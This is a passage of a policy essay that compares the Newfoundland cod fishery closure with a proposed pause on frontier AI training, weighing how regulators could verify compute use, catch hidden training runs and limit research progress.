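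Several of the other measures would test a company's records against something it could not easily rewrite later. For example, researchers could register their plans in advance, and companies could keep meeting notes and code changes for inspection. If a new model turned out to be unexpectedly capable, inspectors would have grounds to ask how the company had achieved it. Like the cod tags, the model's capabilities would be evidence from outside the company's own accounts. But nobody can yet predict accurately how much a given amount of compute should improve a model, so a surprising result would not prove a violation.

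Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Testing a new idea can take only a few chips, and no known method would reliably find every cluster that small. For now, a covert project also needs skilled people, and only some thousands or tens of thousands can advance the frontier. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project will need only compute. Inspectors who watch for suspicious hiring or interview former staff would then have much less to find.

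### What inspectors could use today

Writers disagree about whether verification is ready. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what can be verified now or in the near future. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty that Scher's survey builds on, describes its plan as technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but predicts that it will become less effective as AI methods improve.

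Baker and colleagues expect that companies or states will be able to get around checks based on chips and attached devices until research on those checks makes substantial progress. In the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. He writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres turn back on.

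Much of this disagreement is about what the chips are allowed to do during a pause. Inspectors can confirm with existing methods that a known data centre is switched off. They could probably confirm within a year or so that one is only serving existing models. Checking a cap on research requires auditors with access to logs, code and staff, and even then depends partly on their judgement.

This matters most if the government issues an order before auditors are in place, as the SAFE AI Act would allow. The government could check a shutdown within days using electricity meters and site visits. If it ordered companies to stop training but keep serving customers, it would at first depend largely on their logs and on employees willing to report a violation.

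## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The argument's fourth premise is that no available check or relevant difference between fishing and computing removes the opportunities for false reporting. Electricity metering counts against this premise because it can show whether a known data centre has shut down. The rest of the premise depends on how alike the two cases are. They share several weaknesses, and some of their differences make a pause on AI training harder to enforce than the cod closure.

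### Earlier comparisons

No earlier published work seems to compare a fishery closure with a pause on AI training. The closest is *ICT within limits compared with fisheries within limits* (Ridoux, 2024), a short conference paper on what computing could learn from the European Union's common fisheries policy. Ridoux addresses environmental damage from computing in general. His equivalent of a total allowable catch (TAC) is a ceiling on greenhouse gas emissions, and he would also limit the mass and power of equipment.

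Two of Ridoux's observations also apply to AI. When Europe required crews to declare all their catches, researchers began to study undeclared ones, so even an imperfect duty to report can be a useful start. European regulators also found that limiting catches was not enough, and added limits on fishing effort and fleet capacity. But they learned slowly, since Ridoux dates the policy to 1979 and notes that 88% of stocks were still overfished in 2002. Larsen and Dean expect their cap on AI research to gain only about a year, which leaves little time for trial and error.

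The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) compares limits on compute with tradable permits for carbon emissions. It warns that carbon markets took years to calibrate and that governments issued too many permits, much as the first cod quotas were too high to limit fishing. It also notes that "compute is not harm". Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, but a chip can run for a year without making anything more dangerous.

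### Weaknesses the two cases share

Any rule that permits some of an activity lets people do more of it under the permitted label, as the flounder crews did in 2004. AI companies would have even more room to do this. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company that has cut back its research, 51% of compute still goes to serving customers. If that company had a million H100s, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP by diverting one in sixteen of its customer-serving chips for 90 days.

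A regulator can respond by watching what happens under the exemption and narrowing it if necessary. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, would let companies keep running existing models because those models are not catastrophically dangerous. If later models were that dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor their use or confirm that chips ran only approved models. Lui (2026) warns in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* against putting most of the effort into such checks, since a pause may also need ways to supervise permitted training.

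Canada could not close the fishing grounds beyond its 200-mile limit, just as the United States could not order a Chinese company to stop training. Cod swam across that limit, so foreign crews could catch fish that Canadians had spared. Foreign AI companies do not draw on a shared stock in this way, but they can still build the kind of system that the pause was meant to delay.

The United States has leverage that Canada lacked. A Spanish trawler needed nothing from Canada to catch cod outside the limit, while a foreign AI company needs chips that only a few manufacturers can make. *The Closing Window* proposes tracking chip production so that only monitored data centres receive new chips. This would require cooperation from the countries that make the chips, and it would not recover chips already sold.

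Both cases also have checks that depend on the people being checked. Commercial crews have sent in a falling share of the standard tags on the fish they catch, and scientists could do little except raise the reward. A law can require a company to hand over its log, which would make a refusal visible, but a false log would be harder to deal with.

The pink high-reward tags suggest a partial remedy, because they let scientists measure how much cooperation they got. An auditor could arrange for selected employees to start research jobs whose details the auditor already knew, then count how many were logged with the right label. If 97 out of 100 were, about 3% of jobs of that kind would be missing from the log or mislabelled. This would expose careless record-keeping but not a secret cluster, because the company would not run the planted jobs there, just as a careful poacher would throw away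 a pink tag.

### Confidential figures

Canadian privacy law barred Regular and colleagues from publishing catches for a fishery with fewer than five enterprises, vessels or buyers. Epoch AI lists five American developers as having the most compute: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Under the same rule, a regulator could publish the combined compute of all five but not of any smaller group. If it published a total for two developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

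Companies have commercial reasons to care who can see how much compute they need. In the prospectus it published in October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, could "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

But the same prospectus is good evidence that confidentiality need not prevent disclosure when a company has a strong enough reason to publish. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the prospectus divides the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 by use. Most of the money went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. Outsiders previously had to estimate this split from leaked projections.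 The published figures are six-month totals in dollars and do not separate capabilities research from safety work, so they would not be enough to enforce a cap.

A regulator can also see figures that the public cannot. Canada's fisheries department still has the catch data it withholds, and Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than the audit. Secrecy would be a much greater obstacle if companies could also withhold information from the auditor.

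### Thousands of boats and a handful of companies

Owens recalls in *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* that the 1992 closure put about 30,000 people out of work. Many more could fish for food with a small boat and a handline. A government could not put an observer beside each of these people, but it could put several inside each of five AI companies.

Chip ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Their data centres are also conspicuous because they use so much electricity. OpenAI reported using about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, enough electricity for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

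OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so the companies that rent them the chips should have separate records of the rentals. The Norwegian purchase slips that Gezelius described also involved a second party, since each slip needed two signatures. Some crews still falsified them, which is easier when the buyer doesn't object.

A cloud provider would have mixed motives in reporting on Anthropic's compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, but all three have also invested in it, sell it compute and buy access to its models. Their bills would show how many chips Anthropic rented but not what it did with them. Anthropic has built software to spread work across several suppliers' chips, so an auditor would need records from every supplier for a complete count.

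The check is weakest where a company owns both the chips and the AI laboratory. Google rents out part of its compute, uses part for other products and gives part to DeepMind. Shifting compute between internal uses produces no outside bill. Anthropic is moving partly towards this arrangement by leasing its own data centres, although Forlini reports that outside partners will still manage the sites.

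Having few operators does not prevent misreporting if they can keep observers away. The Soviet Union's Antarctic whaling fleet killed more humpbacks from 1949 to 1972 than all other fleets combined, according to *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972*. The Soviet government sent false reports to the International Whaling Commission and for years obstructed a scheme for international observers. Researchers later found the true scale of the catch in Soviet archives.

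The Soviet whaling case is a better warning than cod about a large organisation that decides to lie. Thousands of fishers who each misreport a little do so for different reasons and by different amounts, while a central office can falsify every figure consistently. But the Soviet Union was a sovereign state and could delay admitting observers. An American company could not lawfully do that if Congress required it to admit them. The fourth premise is therefore much weaker for domestic companies than for a treaty between rival governments.

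### Counting fish and counting chips

For a regulator, the most useful difference between the two cases is that every advanced AI chip comes from a factory, usually with a serial number and a buyer, while cod breed unrecorded and can swim elsewhere. Outsiders have so far gained little from this difference.

Outsiders know the size of Anthropic's computing fleet no more precisely than scientists know the size of the spawning stock of cod. Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1,717,000, which is about three-quarters as wide as the estimate itself. Regular and colleagues estimated the spawning stock in 2024 at 342,000 tonnes, with a 95% range of 246,000 to 475,000, or about two-thirds of the estimate.

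The two kinds of uncertainty have different causes. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose their exact chips, so its researchers infer the numbers from electricity use and spending. An inspector with access to the companies' records and buildings could remove most of that uncertainty, but no legal power would make it possible to count the cod.

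A count of chips would also have to keep up with rapid growth. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Suppose a first count missed 10% of the chips and a registry then recorded every new one. At that growth rate, the missing chips would be about 3% of the total after a year and less than 1% after two. The registry would look steadily more complete, but the missing chips could still do as much computing as before.

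### Custom and commercial rivalry

Cod fishing was central to Newfoundland's economy and culture for almost five centuries, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. People saw jigging a few fish for supper as an ordinary right, and the villagers Gezelius interviewed resented the officers who stopped them. An AI company has no comparable claim to a large training run, so a government could enforce a pause strictly without depriving anyone of food.

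But the company may have a stronger financial motive to cheat. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure. A pause would not cancel those contracts. If the company believed that a competitor was secretly training a better model, it would fear losing the customers whose revenue it needs to pay for the contracts.

A pause that let companies keep serving customers would reduce this pressure. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute. That revenue would help make a pause bearable, as government payments and crab fishing did for the closure in Little Spruce Harbour. It would be less secure than a government payment, because customers could leave for a foreign company that was still improving its models.

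Rivalry also gives AI companies a reason to expose each other's secret training runs, whereas villagers who knew about commercial poachers often kept quiet because they feared violence. Staff who move between companies may bring evidence of such runs with them. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have publicly asked for the means to slow development, so some might also report their own employer.

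Custom could matter more for small experiments. A researcher who thinks of the pause as a ban on giant training runs might see no harm in a test on eight chips, just as the villagers saw no harm in poaching for food. If thousands of researchers reasoned that way, the total compute they used could be large.

### Many small leaks or one hidden run

Unreported catches deplete a fish stock by their total weight, and it makes little difference whether one boat or a hundred caught the fish. But under a full halt on frontier training, a single hidden run could be enough to produce the forbidden model.

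The size of that run follows from four numbers:

hidden compute = chips × hidden share × seconds × FLOP per second for each chip

Suppose a company has one million H100s and hides 6% of its compute for 90 days. Those 60,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, nearly twice the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply to a developer.

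The 6% comes from Larsen and Dean's forecast of the error that would remain after strong auditing. The table applies hidden shares of 1% and 6% to Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025. The last column gives the share each company would have to hide to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

| Developer | Fleet, in H100-equivalents | 1% hidden for 90 days | 6% hidden for 90 days | Share needed for 10²⁶ FLOP |
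|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.0% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 5.2% |

At 6%, all five companies could pass the threshold. At 1%, none could pass it in 90 days, but all except SpaceXAI could within a year. Passing it takes about 32,000 H100s over 90 days, or fewer than 8,000 over a full year.

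These fleet estimates are a year old and probably much too low. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2026, as it roughly did in each of the previous two years, the company now has the equivalent of about 7 million H100s, and hiding less than half of 1% of that for 90 days would be enough. An auditor whose error stayed at 6% would miss four times as much computing power as the year before.

The result also depends on the assumed chip speed. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by comparing their top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. But chips differ in how close they come to their top speed in a real training run. If the average speed were half what the table assumes, 6% of Meta's or SpaceXAI's fleet would fall short of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, while 6% of any of the other three companies' fleets would still pass it.

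The calculation is a worst case in several other ways. Larsen and Dean's 6% covers every kind of error in the disclosure, including honest disagreements about whether a project is safety work, and a company might not be able to combine all of that compute into one training run. The hidden chips would also have to exchange data, but Scher and Thiergart warn that new methods might let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each train a model together. Seven such sites would supply the 32,000.

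A training run that passes 10²⁶ FLOP does not necessarily produce a dangerous model, or even an especially advanced one. If OpenAI openly used half its 2025 fleet for 90 days, the run would come to about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times what it could do by secretly using 6% of the fleet. A concealed model would probably be well behind the best model the company could build openly.

During a long halt, a secret training project would not need to match open development, because nobody would be building in the open. The damage from secret training would also be harder to undo than overfishing. Cod can breed again after a bad year, as the stock's growth after 2005 showed, but once a company has trained a model, anyone who obtains the file can copy and run it without repeating the training.

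A single large run is easier to find than the same amount of computing spread over thousands of small jobs. With the earlier allowance for cooling and other equipment, 32,000 H100s would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 homes use. A separate site of that size would be hard to hide from the local utility. In a company's known data centres, the same load would be a small part of the total, but the company would have to make a false entry in its log to explain what the chips were doing.

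Inspectors could look for that entry by re-running a sample of the declared work, once the technology is ready. In the example of a million chips, the secret run would take up 3.2% of the compute. If inspectors picked 100 pieces of declared work at random, weighted by compute, they would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry, which would be enough to detect a large training run. By contrast, an observer who watched 100 fishing trips out of thousands could estimate how much crews discarded but would miss most of the individual offenders.

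Under a cap on research, the harm from undeclared use grows with the amount hidden, much as it does in a fishery. A company with a million H100s and a 15% allowance could lawfully use 150,000 chips for capabilities research, enough for 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Secretly using another 6% of its chips would be serious cheating, but most of the slowdown would remain. The danger of a single hidden run is therefore mainly a reason not to rely on company records for a complete halt.

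### Progress that a limit on training runs would miss

The cod closure restricted fishing, but cod were also dying of other causes. If the fisheries department is right about how many died naturally in the early 1990s, the stock would have shrunk even if everyone had obeyed the closure. A ban on large training runs could fail for a similar reason, because better methods also advance AI by letting developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

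Lifland warns of this problem, which he calls a "software overhang". If a rule delayed only training runs, companies would keep accumulating better methods and could apply them all at once when the runs resumed. Lifland says his confidence in the post is medium, and the argument supports the limits on research that he and his colleagues favour.

Suppose that an AI system's capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose also that in an ordinary year the compute available for a training run grows fourfold and the methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows twelvefold. The table uses this simple model and these invented rates to compare some one-year rules.

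| Rule for one year | Growth in available compute | Growth in efficiency | Effective compute of the first large run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4× | 3× | 12× |
| No large runs; research continues as before | 4× | 3× | 12× |
| No large runs; research also slows | 4× | 1.5× | 6× |
| No large runs; research slows and the supply of chips stops growing | 1× | 1.5× | 1.5× |

In the second row, companies could report every chip-hour truthfully and start no forbidden training run, and the first model after the pause would still use as much effective compute as if there had been no pause. Accurate reporting would not fix this, because the rule limits the wrong quantity.

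That row assumes that methods improve equally fast without large training runs, but they might improve faster. Postponing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would free enough compute for 100,000 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP, which is large enough to develop many new methods. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used most of its research and development compute in 2024 for research and experiments rather than final training runs, and sees the same pattern at other companies. A ban on final runs would still allow that work.

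On the other hand, a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and researchers forbidden to train large models could not test this. They would also lose the chance to learn from a new model's mistakes. If this slowed the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to twofold, effective compute after the pause would grow eightfold instead of twelvefold. There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that "only a handful" of people truly understand the importance of software progress.

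AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a company that resumed larger training runs would return to its old rate of progress or quickly reach the level it would have reached without stopping. Its author expects an outcome between the two. Even a company with better methods and more chips needs time to prepare a run, complete it and fix what goes wrong.

A pause could still be worthwhile even if AI development later caught up completely. For a year nobody would have had the more capable models, and governments could have used the time to appoint inspectors and write rules. Lifland's argument is strongest against a pause that ends with no new safeguards, and weaker if the pause gives regulators time to prepare a longer-lasting limit.

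Limits on research would not remove all of the overhang. AI Impacts uses the word mainly for a company's ability to scale up training compute quickly once it is allowed to. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, a company could keep buying chips and use them to serve customers. If the cap ended, it could switch those chips to training, which is why effective compute in the third row still rises sixfold.

Canada could not bring back the capelin or warm the water, so it could control only the deaths from fishing. A government that wants to slow AI can restrict research as well as training. *The Closing Window* proposes banning training above a compute threshold and restricting research that would make the threshold less effective. The research restriction is much harder to check, since useful experiments can be small and inspectors would have to judge what each was for.

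Limiting the supply of chips would be easier to check, and it comes closest to Europe's limits on the capacity of its fishing fleet. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a "compute quota", a yearly limit on how much AI computing power manufacturers may produce. Inspectors could enforce it at a few factories without reading any AI company's log. But it would probably raise the price of compute for everyone, including people who can barely afford it now and have nothing to do with frontier training. Companies could also still use the chips they already have for any research they liked.
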